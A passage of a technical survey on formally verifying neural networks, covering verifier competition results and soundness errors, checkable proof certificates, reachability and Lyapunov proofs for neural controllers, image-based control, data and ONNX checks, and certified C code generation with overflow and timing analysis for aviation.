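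α,β-CROWN proved every property of the image classifier VGG16 but only 62% of those of the vision transformers, even though VGG16, the largest network, has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers. One reason is the size of the input regions. The VGG16 properties range from changes to a single pixel up to changes to all 150,528, and when only one pixel changes, most neurons stay on or stay off throughout the region. Those neurons need no splitting, however many parameters feed them. The time limits also differ, averaging 20 minutes for each VGG16 instance and 100 seconds for each transformer instance.

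Transformers, the design behind modern language models, also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. They multiply computed values together and apply softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into shares adding up to 1. Neither operation splits into two straight lines as ReLU does. The benchmark's designers had to shrink the networks to two or three layers to make them verifiable. They also removed instances that simple bound propagation could prove and most of those where an attack succeeded, so the 62% applies only to the harder cases.

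The traffic-sign networks are hard to verify for a different reason. They restrict most weights to +1 or −1 and use activation functions that jump between these two values. No tool proved any of their properties. Even a very small network can be hard to verify if the property covers a large region of inputs. The drone controller has only 275 parameters, but just two of the 13 tools proved any of its properties.

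The ReluSplitter benchmark shows most directly that a network's size and the difficulty of verifying it are different things. It rewrites a network to compute exactly the same function with more neurons that can be either on or off. The property being checked holds for both versions or for neither, but the verifier has more cases to consider in the rewritten one. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances, while PyRAT settled 78% and SuperSimple 43%.

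Training also affects how often a verifier runs out of time. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six networks with certified training, in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. For one design trained and tested for changes of 2/255, it timed out on 6.6% of the images. When the same design was trained and tested at 8/255, only 1.3% timed out, although the regions were four times as wide in every pixel. Training for larger changes had made the bounds tighter, but it also lowered accuracy, as described earlier.

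### When the verifier is wrong

Like other large programs, verifiers have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof looks the same as a true one. The competition counts a proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so the number of wrong answers in the table is a minimum.

The organisers tightened the check on counterexamples in 2026. Earlier editions accepted inputs that broke the stated conditions by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received points for a "counterexample" just outside the permitted region. Now the input must satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organisers compute the output themselves with one fixed program. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.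 A borderline counterexample may still hold on one machine and fail on another.

Most of the recorded errors have an ordinary explanation. Agate's 955 errors include many invalid counterexamples, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. The errors of NeuralSAT and nnenum are more worrying because both are established tools. On the text classifiers alone, NeuralSAT gave 86 wrong answers and nnenum gave 54.

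The competition does not check whether a tool's claimed proofs are valid, as SobolBox's results show. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports that a property holds if it finds no value that violates it. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", yet 204 of them earned full points. On ACAS Xu, SobolBox scored higher than four tools whose methods are designed to be sound.

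The vision transformer results show a similar weakness. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than any other tool. Those proofs may be correct, but the benchmark can hardly expose wrong ones, because its designers had removed nearly all the instances with known counterexamples. On another benchmark, ACT gave wrong answers for seven of the eight instances that had counterexamples. The transformer result also accounts for 38.5 of the 56 points by which α,β-CROWN fell short of the maximum.

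Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. The 3SAT benchmark is built from logical formulas, and its designers know which ones can be made true. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers on it and CORA gave one. Rounding may have caused some of these errors, because an output that should reach exactly 1 can come out slightly lower.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks trained to contain counterexamples that ordinary attacks cannot find. It exposed bugs in three well-established tools: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The 2026 competition included a version with 60 instances, on which NeuralSAT made eight errors and α,β-CROWN made one, its only error that year. α,β-CROWN still found 45 of the hidden counterexamples, more than any other tool. But these networks are small, and a verifier that passes the test may still have bugs that appear only on other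 kinds of network.

### Proofs that a small program can check

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a mature verifier correct as close to infeasible, because such a tool is a complex library that runs on several platforms. Instead, the verifier can output a proof that a much smaller program checks. An error in the verifier then does no harm as long as the checker is correct.

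The method relies on Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities. If a set of inequalities has no solution, we can always multiply each of them by some number that is zero or more and add them up to reach an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −0.5. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the exact conditions. For inequalities written as A·x ≤ b, with the multipliers in a list λ, the checker confirms that

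λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0

The first condition keeps every inequality pointing the same way, the second makes all the variables cancel, and the third leaves the contradiction.

The proof that y is at most 2.5 needs one such list for each of its three cases. Each list shows that y cannot be 2.5 or more:

| Case | Inequalities, with multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| h1 on, h2 on | 1 × (−2·x1 ≤ −2.5), 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
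| h1 on, h2 off | 1 × (−x1 − x2 ≤ −2.5), 1 × (x1 ≤ 1), 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| h1 off | 1 × (−h2 ≤ −2.5), 1 × (h2 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 ≤ 1), 0.5 × (x1 ≤ 1), 0.5 × (−x2 ≤ 1) | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

A checker needs only multiplication and addition to confirm these sums. It also has to confirm that the cases cover every input, and that the upper line for h2 in the last row is valid. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), a full certificate contains a copy of the verifier's search tree, with a list of multipliers at each leaf. Any tighter bounds the verifier derived during the search appear as lemmas, which the checker also confirms.

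Marabou produces certificates of this kind. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a separate checker to give stronger, independent guarantees for its proofs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes this checker as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification, meaning that the checker has itself been proved correct.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a certificate's size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so the certificate for even a small network may need a lot of memory. The competition does not yet require certificates, although its organisers name this as a long-term goal. Until it does, an engineer who wants to use a proof as safety evidence can at least run a second verifier built on a different method, since two unrelated programs are less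 likely to share a bug.

### One property, one network, one region

A correct proof covers only the property, network and input region that the engineer gave to the verifier. Changing any of them can make the result false. The two-neuron network's output is at most 2.5 for inputs between −1 and 1, but if a sensor delivers x1 = 1.3 and x2 = 0, the output is 2.6. If retraining raises the h1-to-y weight from 1 to 1.3, the output is also 2.6 at (1, 1), which is still in the original region. The proof also doesn't establish whether the alarm should sound at (0.4, 0.9), because that is a different property.

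The ten ACAS Xu properties become 186 separate problems because the competition checks four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. This led to 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Three of the counterexamples are to property 3, on the three networks for which Katz and colleagues never intended it.

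## Proofs about a network inside a control loop

The properties proved so far concern a single run of a network. The ten for ACAS Xu restrict individual advisories, but each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still give a series of advisories that ends in a collision.

To prove something about a whole encounter, engineers need a model of the plant, their name for the vehicle or machine that the network controls:

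x(t+1) = g(x(t), f(x(t)))

Here x(t) is the state (such as positions and speeds) at step t, f is the network, and g computes the next state from the current state and the network's output.

Suppose the two-neuron network steers a vehicle instead of sounding an alarm. Let x1 be the vehicle's distance to the right of a centre line in metres, and keep x2 at 0. At each step, the vehicle moves left by a quarter of the output:

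x1(t+1) = x1(t) − 0.25·y(t)

To the right of the line, y = 2·x1, so the distance halves at every step. If the steering were five times as strong, the vehicle would jump from 0.4 to −0.6 and stay there, because the output is 0 when x1 is negative. The network is the same in both cases, so a proof about the network alone cannot show whether the vehicle will approach the line.

### Following a set of states through time

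Reachability analysis computes which states the loop can reach from a whole set of starting states:

1. Start with a box that contains every permitted initial state.
2. Bound the network's outputs over that box, using bound propagation.
3. Apply the plant model to the box and the output bounds, and enclose all the possible next states in a new shape.
4. Check that the new shape avoids the unsafe states.
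5. Repeat from step 2 with the new shape until the time limit.

A real plant's state also changes between the network's readings. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a common solution, which is to hold the network's output constant until the next reading and compute bounds that enclose the plant's whole path in between.

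Each enclosure is usually a little too large, and the next step starts from it. In the steering example, the error grows even though the bounds on the network are exact at every step:

| Step | True range of x1 | Enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.15 to 0.25 | −0.25 to 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.075 to 0.125 | −0.575 to 0.65 |

At step 1, the output lies between 1.2 and 2. The largest output occurs only when x1 = 1, but the calculation combines it with the smallest x1, which gives 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. After three steps, the calculation no longer rules out a drift of half a metre to the left.

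*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this step-by-step method concrete reachability. Symbolic reachability treats several steps as one large calculation and keeps the formulas that link them. In the example, it would keep y = 2·x1, find that x1(t+1) = 0.5·x1(t), and produce the true ranges. The larger calculation is harder to solve. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the resulting choice between precise solvers that cannot handle large networks and fast ones that lose too much precision. Its method applies branch and bound to the whole loop, splitting the network's neurons and refining the plant's bounds together.

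### What the tools can prove

A yearly friendly competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural networks used as controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest edition, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks. The table gives the best result that any tool achieved, with a violation meaning that a tool found a run that breaks the requirement:

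| Benchmark | State variables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | proved |
| VerticalCAS collision avoidance | 3 | 3 cases proved, 5 violated |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | proved for all three controllers |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | one controller proved, one violated |
| Robot navigation | 4 | proved for both controllers |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unsolved |
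| CartPole | 4 | proved only for a smaller starting set |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | proved |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | proved |
| Airplane | 12 | violated |

VerticalCAS belongs to the same family as ACAS Xu but advises pilots to climb or descend. In the benchmark, an aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and descends towards it. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved that they do if the pilot always chooses the middle permitted acceleration, but found a violation with the same networks if the pilot always chooses the worst. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so a violation is not yet a near collision.

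Results also depend on assumptions about timing. Three tools proved the single-pendulum requirement for a network that reads the state every 0.05 seconds. Immrax models the network as responding continuously, and it found a violation under that assumption.

The number of state variables predicts difficulty poorly. The two benchmarks that remain unsolved have only four each, while CORA proved the quadrotor requirement in 33 seconds. On the same requirement, CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour, and JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundred times narrower.

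In CartPole, the network moves a cart to balance a pole and acts every 0.02 seconds. The pole must be almost still between the eighth and tenth seconds, so a proof has to cover 500 steps. CORA completed the proof after each of the four starting ranges was shrunk to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original set of starting states. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the large number of steps made the proof difficult, which is consistent with the way errors accumulate from step to step.

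For spacecraft docking, they blame the requirement, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other craft. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the requirement is nonlinear in the state variables. This is probably only part of the explanation. JuliaReach proved the same limit after halving the range of starting velocities, and CORA's enclosure "explodes" over time even though its simulated runs look stable.

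Training a controller on whole sets of states can make its control loop easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a navigation controller with ordinary training and 2 seconds to verify one trained on sets.

All these networks are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the previous edition, which used the same benchmarks. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the returning tools solved essentially the same cases in both years, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

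### Certificates that cover unlimited time

A reachability proof normally covers only the time up to its last step. A Lyapunov function can extend the guarantee indefinitely. It assigns each state a number V(x), similar to energy, that is 0 at the target state and positive everywhere else. At every step it must fall by at least a fixed share κ, which lies between 0 and 1:

V(next(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

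For the steering example, V(x) = x1 works on the range from 0 to 1, with κ = 0.5. If the inequality holds for every state in that range, V is at most half its initial value after one step and a quarter after two, so the vehicle keeps approaching the line however long it runs. The verifier checks only one step, so no error accumulates.

The argument fails if a step leads to a state where nobody has checked the inequality. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give a condition that prevents this. For every x in a box B, one of two things must be true:

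- V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- V(next(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and next(x) is in B.

Any state in B with V below the chosen level ρ then leads to another such state, and the same argument applies to that next state. Requiring V to decrease throughout the box would be simpler, but Li and colleagues expect that check to fail often, even when V is a valid certificate for a smaller region.

A barrier certificate proves that a system stays safe, without proving that it reaches a target. It is a function h that is zero or positive exactly on a chosen set of safe states. For a plant that moves continuously, the inequality is

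rate of change of h ≥ −α·h(x), wherever h(x) ≥ 0

with α greater than zero. At the edge of the set h is 0, so it cannot fall and the state cannot cross. Further inside, h may fall, but only slowly when it is close to 0. For a system that moves in steps, the two conditions given earlier for a set S do the same job: every state in S obeys the safety limits, and its next state is also in S.

Nobody knows a suitable V or h for most systems, so developers train a second network to serve as one, often together with the controller. The verifier treats the certificate, controller and plant as one large function. A badly trained certificate cannot produce a false proof, because the inequality would fail somewhere. Developers can feed such failures back into the training, or train directly on the verifier's bounds, as in certified training. Li and colleagues report that training on the bounds made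 a model for a two-dimensional quadrotor five times faster to verify.

The 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe had two benchmarks of this kind. The first consists of the 12 problems about a set S described earlier, with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The second concerns the stability of the drone controller mentioned earlier and has six state variables. Each of its 80 problems covers a ring of states where V lies between two random values, and the tools had about half a minute per problem. A counterexample shows that this particular V does not fall as required, but the drone might still be stable there.

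Six variables is still a small number. A verifier that halves a box along every dimension creates 64 smaller boxes when there are six variables and 4,096 when there are twelve.

Certificates and reachability proofs both depend on the plant model g. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the drone benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, so its proofs apply to a drone that moves as that network predicts. Engineers can allow for modelling errors by adding a disturbance to the model. If wind can push the steered vehicle up to 0.1 metres to the right at each step, then x1(t+1) ≤ 0.5·x1(t) + 0.1, so a vehicle that starts within 0.2 metres of the line stays within that distance. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but engineers still need evidence that the real disturbance never exceeds 0.1 metres.

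### A camera in the loop

The networks in these benchmarks receive the state as numbers. If a network steers by camera, the proof also needs a model of the images that the camera could produce in each state, and nobody can write that set of images down as a formula. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, put a generative model in place of the camera. (This is Sydney Katz, not the lead author of *Reluplex*.)

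*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) examines a system that steers a Cessna along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ from a picture taken by a wing camera. The formula −0.74p − 0.44θ then sets the steering angle. The pictures were originally 200 × 360 pixels in colour, but the network receives only 8 × 16 grey pixels.

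The researchers built the proof as follows:

1. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, at random positions and headings along 200 metres of one runway.
2. They trained a generator to draw such images from p, θ and two extra numbers. The extra numbers account for differences between images with the same p and θ, such as how much of a painted dash is visible.
3. They trained a simpler ReLU network to copy the generator, because the verifier could not handle the original.
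4. They joined this copy to the steering network, which gave a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.
5. They divided the possible values of p and θ into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and used the plant equations to find which cells could come next.

The proof shows that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it, provided that its heading error is reasonably small. The result is inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which may not have room to turn. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrinks to a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds. The set then stops changing, so this reachability proof does cover unlimited time.

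The guarantee holds only for images the generator can produce. To check coverage, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. For the version they used, even the worst match differed only slightly, in the angle of the runway's edge line. This is good evidence for one stretch of runway in one simulator, but they left other weather and times of day to future work. They also limited the two extra numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, rather than −1 and 1, because the generator produced flawed images near the ends of the range.

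A more faithful substitute for the camera can narrow the gap. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the generator's arbitrary extra numbers with physical quantities such as lighting, so an engineer can see which conditions a proof covers. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the new model scored 0.904 on unseen taxiing images, compared with 0.849 for the copied generator, which is about the same size. For colour images of a road, the scores were 0.823 and 0.489.

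They also improved the proof method and tested it on a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an older generator that draws grey images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failing run in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The network probably didn't cause most of the failures, since even a car braking at full strength from the start would hit the obstacle from just under a third of the starting states. The calculation took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. With the new colour model, they settled 82% of the cells in 550 hours, and nearly all of the rest were still unanalysed.

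For the colour result, the researchers replaced the benchmark's original distance-estimating network with a simpler one. The original uses attention, the main operation in transformers, and in about ten hours the method could prove only 10 cells for a network of that size. It proved 120 for the simpler network, whose distance estimates were off by 0.38 metres on average instead of 0.17.

Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to a real camera, and they have trained and tested it only on simulated images. They propose training on real camera data next, which would show how closely such a model can match recorded images.

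## Static checks of data, training code and generated code

A proof about a network starts from the trained weights. It does not cover the data or training code that produced them, or the C code that will use them on the device. Engineers can check all three without running the component.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that went through many of these steps. The project's network estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. No on-board sensor measures this weight, so operators currently rely on a very pessimistic estimate. The network receives 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals.

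### Labels, duplicates, leakage and gaps in the data

The simplest label check is a rule about which labels are possible. For the helicopter, a script can reject any example whose recorded weight is below the empty weight or above the maximum take-off weight. A label that is wrong by 200 kilograms but within those limits will pass. To find such errors, developers can train several networks on different parts of the data and send a reviewer the examples where prediction and label differ most. For images, they can also ask a second person to label a sample. Neither method is likely to reveal a mistake that affects all the labels alike. If every recorded weight left out the passengers' luggage, the labels would still be consistent with one another.

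Exact duplicates are easy to find because identical files have identical checksums. Finding near-duplicates, such as neighbouring frames of a video, requires a similarity measure and a chosen threshold. Both kinds do the most harm when one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 test examples are copies of training examples. If the network gets all the copies right and 90% of the rest, its measured error rate is 8%, although it is wrong on 10% of new cases.

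This is one form of leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the training process. Leakage can also occur without copies. Two recordings that start half a second apart in the same take-off share 24 of their 25 readings and have almost the same weight. A random split could put one in each set, and the network could score well by recognising the take-off. Developers can prevent this by assigning whole flights to one set or the other, and a script can confirm that no flight number appears in both. This works only if the developers kept the flight numbers.

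Developers also compare the data with the operational design domain. For the weight estimator, the domain is a range for each of the 14 parameters. Valot and colleagues allow developers to narrow the domain where the data are too sparse or the network performs badly, and a set of rules marks the output as invalid outside the domain. A chart of each parameter's values shows whether part of its range is empty, but not whether some combination of values is missing. Dividing each range into a low and a high half gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. The project's test set has 2,110 samples, so it can cover at most 13% of them. Many of the others may never occur in flight, but an engineer has to decide which ones. Even if the data covered every combination, some samples may be untypical or have the wrong label.

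### Shapes and numbers in the training code

Training programs work on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a fixed size in each dimension. Many operations require these sizes to match. For example, a 2 × 2 table of weights can multiply a list of two inputs but not a list of three. Most training code is in Python, which normally reports a mismatch only when it runs the faulty line. A static checker can find the error without running the program, by tracking the sizes through each operation. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a specification language, Vehicle, that includes tensor sizes in the type of each variable, so its type checker can find mismatches before verification begins.

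A shape mismatch that stops the program does little harm, because the developer notices it. Other mismatches go unnoticed because common libraries stretch arrays of different shapes to fit each other, a feature called broadcasting. Suppose the correct answers are 2 and 4 and the network predicts both exactly. If the program stores the predictions as a column and the answers as a flat list, subtracting them gives a 2 × 2 table containing 0, −2, 2 and 0. The mean squared error is then 2 instead of 0. The lowest value this faulty loss can reach is 1, when the network predicts 3 both times, so training teaches the network to give the average answer whatever the input. Because every operation is legal, a shape checker can find the fault only if the programmer has declared that the loss function takes two flat lists of equal length.

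Numerical faults include taking the logarithm of zero, dividing by zero and overflow. Softmax, which turns scores into shares, computes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the exponential of 89 is larger than that. The exponential of a score of 100 therefore overflows to infinity, and the program divides infinity by infinity. The result is a special value called "not a number", which can spread to all the weights at the next training step.

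The usual remedy is to subtract the largest score from all the scores first. The largest exponent is then zero, so the sum of the exponentials is at least 1. But an analyser that tracks only a separate interval for each variable does not record how each score relates to the largest one, so it cannot prove this and raises a false alarm. Training code produces many such alarms because the weights change at every step and the analyser has no firm limits for them.

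### What a model file leaves open

After training, developers usually export the network to a file in an exchange format, most commonly ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which most verification tools also read. The file contains the weights and a graph whose nodes each name an operator, such as "Add" or "Conv". ONNX comes with a checker, but according to its documentation, loading a model does not run the checker, and a model that passes the check may still contain nodes that break the specification.

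The ONNX specification is often vague. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its page on convolution, the main operation in image networks, explains the operation in one sentence: it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". For other details, such as the broadcasting rules for addition, the specification refers readers to the documentation of other software.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, distinguish four levels of detail at which a description can fix what a network computes:

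- Level 0 gives the mathematical formulas.
- Level 1 adds the number format and what happens outside its range, such as the result of 127 + 1 in an 8-bit integer that can go no higher than 127.
- Level 2 adds the order of every single addition and multiplication, which affects rounding.
- Level 3 adds how the compiler and processor carry out each operation.

By their account, ONNX more or less reaches level 0, although some operators lack critical details. It falls short of level 1 because it does not define what happens outside the range.

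These omissions also affect proofs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) points out that the standard language for properties depends on the meaning of ONNX files, which still has no formal definition. A verifier and a code generator could therefore interpret the same file differently, and the proof would then be about a different function from the one the generated code computes.

An unconfirmed bug report suggests how this could happen. In *X-CUBE-AI 10.2.1 / ST Edge AI Core 2.2.0*, a post on a chip maker's forum, DatTran (2026) reports that a tool for embedded processors ignores dilation, the setting that spaces out the input values a convolution combines. A convolution slides a small filter along its input. With three weights and a dilation of 4, the filter should combine the 1st, 5th and 9th values, but according to the post the tool combines three neighbouring ones. The output then has 86 values instead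 of 80, so a shape check would catch the error. If the tool had also added less padding at the ends of the input, the output could have had the correct length but the wrong values.

*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (2023) examined 200 reported issues in the programs that convert PyTorch and TensorFlow models to ONNX. A third of the reported failures involved semantically incorrect models, and about 75% of the defects were in the stage that translates individual nodes. The true share of incorrect models may well be higher, because users notice crashes but have to compare outputs to discover that a model is wrong.

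The SONNX working group is preparing a restricted version of ONNX for safety-related systems. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* reports some of its results. For each of a small set of operators, the researchers first wrote a description in words, formulas and examples. They then wrote a mathematical definition and a concrete implementation in the proof tool Why3, and proved that the implementation matches the definition. They extracted C code from the proved implementation.

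Valot and colleagues exported the helicopter's network to ordinary ONNX instead of this profile. They object that few machine learning developers have adopted the profile and that its strict definitions rule out optimisations for particular hardware. They rebuilt the algorithm in Scade, a design tool for safety-critical software, and then checked the Scade model against the ONNX file by inspection. This is practical for a network with one main layer but would take much longer for one with dozens of different operators.

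### From a network to plain C

De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022), in *ACETONE*, introduced a program that turns a trained feedforward network into C code for safety-critical systems. It works in four steps, as Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, explain:

1. A parser reads the model file and creates an object for each layer.
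2. A scheduler orders the layers so that each one comes after those that supply its inputs.
3. A template for each type of layer produces the C code for that layer.
4. The generator joins the pieces into one function, which passes results from layer to layer through buffers of fixed size.

For the two-neuron network, code of this kind could look as follows:

```
static const float W1[2][2] = {{1.0f, 1.0f}, {1.0f, -1.0f}};
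static const float W2[2] = {1.0f, 1.0f};

float network(const float x[2]) {
    float h[2];
    float y = 0.0f;
    for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++) {
        float z = 0.0f;
        for (int j = 0; j < 2; j++) {
            z += W1[i][j] * x[j];
        }
        h[i] = (z > 0.0f) ? z : 0.0f;
    }
    for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++) {
        y += W2[i] * h[i];
    }
    return y;
}
```

Developers of safety-critical C normally follow a set of coding rules. The best known, MISRA C, began in the car industry. Among other things, it forbids functions that call themselves and memory allocation while the program runs, because both make it hard to tell in advance how much memory the program needs. The function above does neither, but not every generated program avoids both. Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues, in *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device*, used NeuralCasting, a generator that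 can either build the weights into the program or allocate memory for them at run time. They built the weights in, which follows the rule against run-time allocation.

Fixed sizes also make memory use easy to calculate. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, which take up 52 kilobytes at four bytes each. Two buffers of 50 numbers are enough for the results of its layers and take up another 400 bytes.

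Generators support only some layer types. In 2025, neither ACETONE nor a similar program, onnx2c, could translate the helicopter network because the network contains an LSTM, a layer that carries information from one time step to the next. This is another reason Valot and colleagues used Scade, which has its own C code generator.

### Proving the absence of overflow and invalid memory access

For every point in a program, an analyser such as Astrée computes a set that contains all the values each variable can have there. In the function above, i and j can only be 0 or 1 where the program uses them, and every array has two entries in each dimension, so no access can fall outside an array. The program contains no division, so it cannot divide by zero.

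To check for overflow, the analyser needs the range of the inputs. If both lie between −1 and 1, then z is between −2 and 2 and y is between 0 and 4, which are the interval bounds from earlier. Without a stated range, both inputs could be close to 3.4 × 10³⁸ and their sum would overflow, so the analyser would raise an alarm. An analyser that did not count the loop's passes would find no upper limit on z, because each pass can add up to 1. Since the loop always runs exactly twice, the analyser can treat it as two separate additions.

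In aviation, this analysis supports the use of other tools, as Urban and Miné explain. Frama-C proves contracts for individual C functions, assuming that the program has no invalid pointers or overflows. The CompCert compiler is mathematically proven to produce an executable that behaves like the source code, provided the source has no undefined behaviour, such as reading outside an array. Astrée establishes these assumptions for the whole program, and CompCert's proof then extends the results from the source code to the executable. Another tool, StackAnalyzer, examines the executable to find the most stack memory it can use.

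The helicopter network was harder to bound because its LSTM layer feeds its results back at every time step. The original design passed them through ReLU, whose output has no upper limit. Valot and colleagues replaced ReLU and the layer's other activation functions with a clamp that keeps values between 0 and 1. The layer's memory starts at zero and can now grow by at most 1 per step, so after 25 steps it is at most 25, and the value fed back never exceeds 1. They used interval bound propagation to show that every intermediate value fits its number format. Because the clamp changes what the network computes, they note that the network may need further training to meet its accuracy requirement.

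The developers also keep the weights in a data file separate from the code and require the overall size of the weights to stay below its value before training. The algorithm has to work for any weights within this limit, so they can retrain the network without changing or rechecking the code.

### How long one run can take

A correct answer can still come too late, so engineers need to know the worst-case execution time, the longest that a piece of code can take for any permitted input. Measuring many runs can miss the slowest case. Static tools such as aiT and OTAWA instead compute an upper bound from the executable. They list the possible paths through the code and the maximum number of passes through each loop, use a model of the processor to work out how long each instruction can take, and find the slowest path.

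A feedforward network is well suited to timing analysis. An ACAS Xu network performs the same 13,000 multiplications for every input, and the only branches are the ReLUs, whose two outcomes take about the same time. A route planner that searches until it finds a path may take much longer on some inputs than on others. But *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) observes that the code inside common machine learning frameworks is often unsuitable for timing analysis. This is another reason to generate simple C.

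The time taken by memory access is harder to predict than the time taken by arithmetic. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and a read takes much longer if the data are not there. Cerioli and colleagues analysed a network with about 3 million parameters that removes noise from speech. They ran it on Patmos, a processor designed for predictable timing. Their upper bound on its running time was 64.4 million clock cycles, 2.25 times the 28.6 million they measured.

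Their cache figures account for much of the difference. The tool could not work out the address of any of the 1.74 million data accesses, so it counted none as cache hits and added 21 cycles for each. This comes to 36.5 million cycles, or 57% of the bound. Instructions caused almost no delay, with at most 39 cache misses, because the program consists of short loops that run many times.

The paper concludes that the network meets its deadline, but that is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The measured run took 0.36 seconds at 80 million cycles per second. Each run processes one short frame of sound, and a new frame arrives every few hundredths of a second at the usual sampling rates for speech.

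Code that uses the cache well is much faster. De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues (2023) report in *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems* that rewriting ACETONE's convolutions as matrix multiplications halved the measured time on average. Dividing the matrices into blocks that suit the processor's registers and caches reduced the time by 98%. They also derived formulas for choosing the block sizes, which cut cache misses by up to 60% and should make tighter time bounds possible.

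Using several processor cores adds another problem, because they compete for the same memory. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues extended ACETONE to divide a network's layers among cores and tested it on an image network based on GoogLeNet:

| | One core, cycles | Four cores, cycles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, static bound | 29.0 billion | 26.8 billion | 8% |
| Whole network, measured | 2.42 billion | 2.22 billion | 8% |
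| Part that can run in parallel, static bound | 4.81 billion | 2.60 billion | 46% |
| Part that can run in parallel, measured | 272 million | 186 million | 31% |

The overall gain is small because two convolution layers that run before the network splits into branches account for 83% of the one-core bound. The researchers took their measurements on a test board, but OTAWA has no model of that board's chip, so they calculated the bounds for a simpler one. The bounds are therefore not guaranteed to hold on the board.

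The researchers did not analyse how much the cores delay one another, and assumed that a safety margin would cover it. The delay can be large. Loading the input took 3.4 times as long when all four cores did it at once as it did on a single core. In the parallel part, some cores also had to wait for others to read their data. Graphics processors and other accelerators share memory among many more units, and their makers often don't publish enough detail to build a timing model. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues write that aviation is not yet ready to use dedicated accelerators.

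### A clean program with a wrong weight

If bad labels had led training to set the last entry of W1 to 1 instead of −1, the C code would differ only by a missing minus sign. Every array access would still be valid, and the bounds on z and y and the time and memory needed would stay the same.

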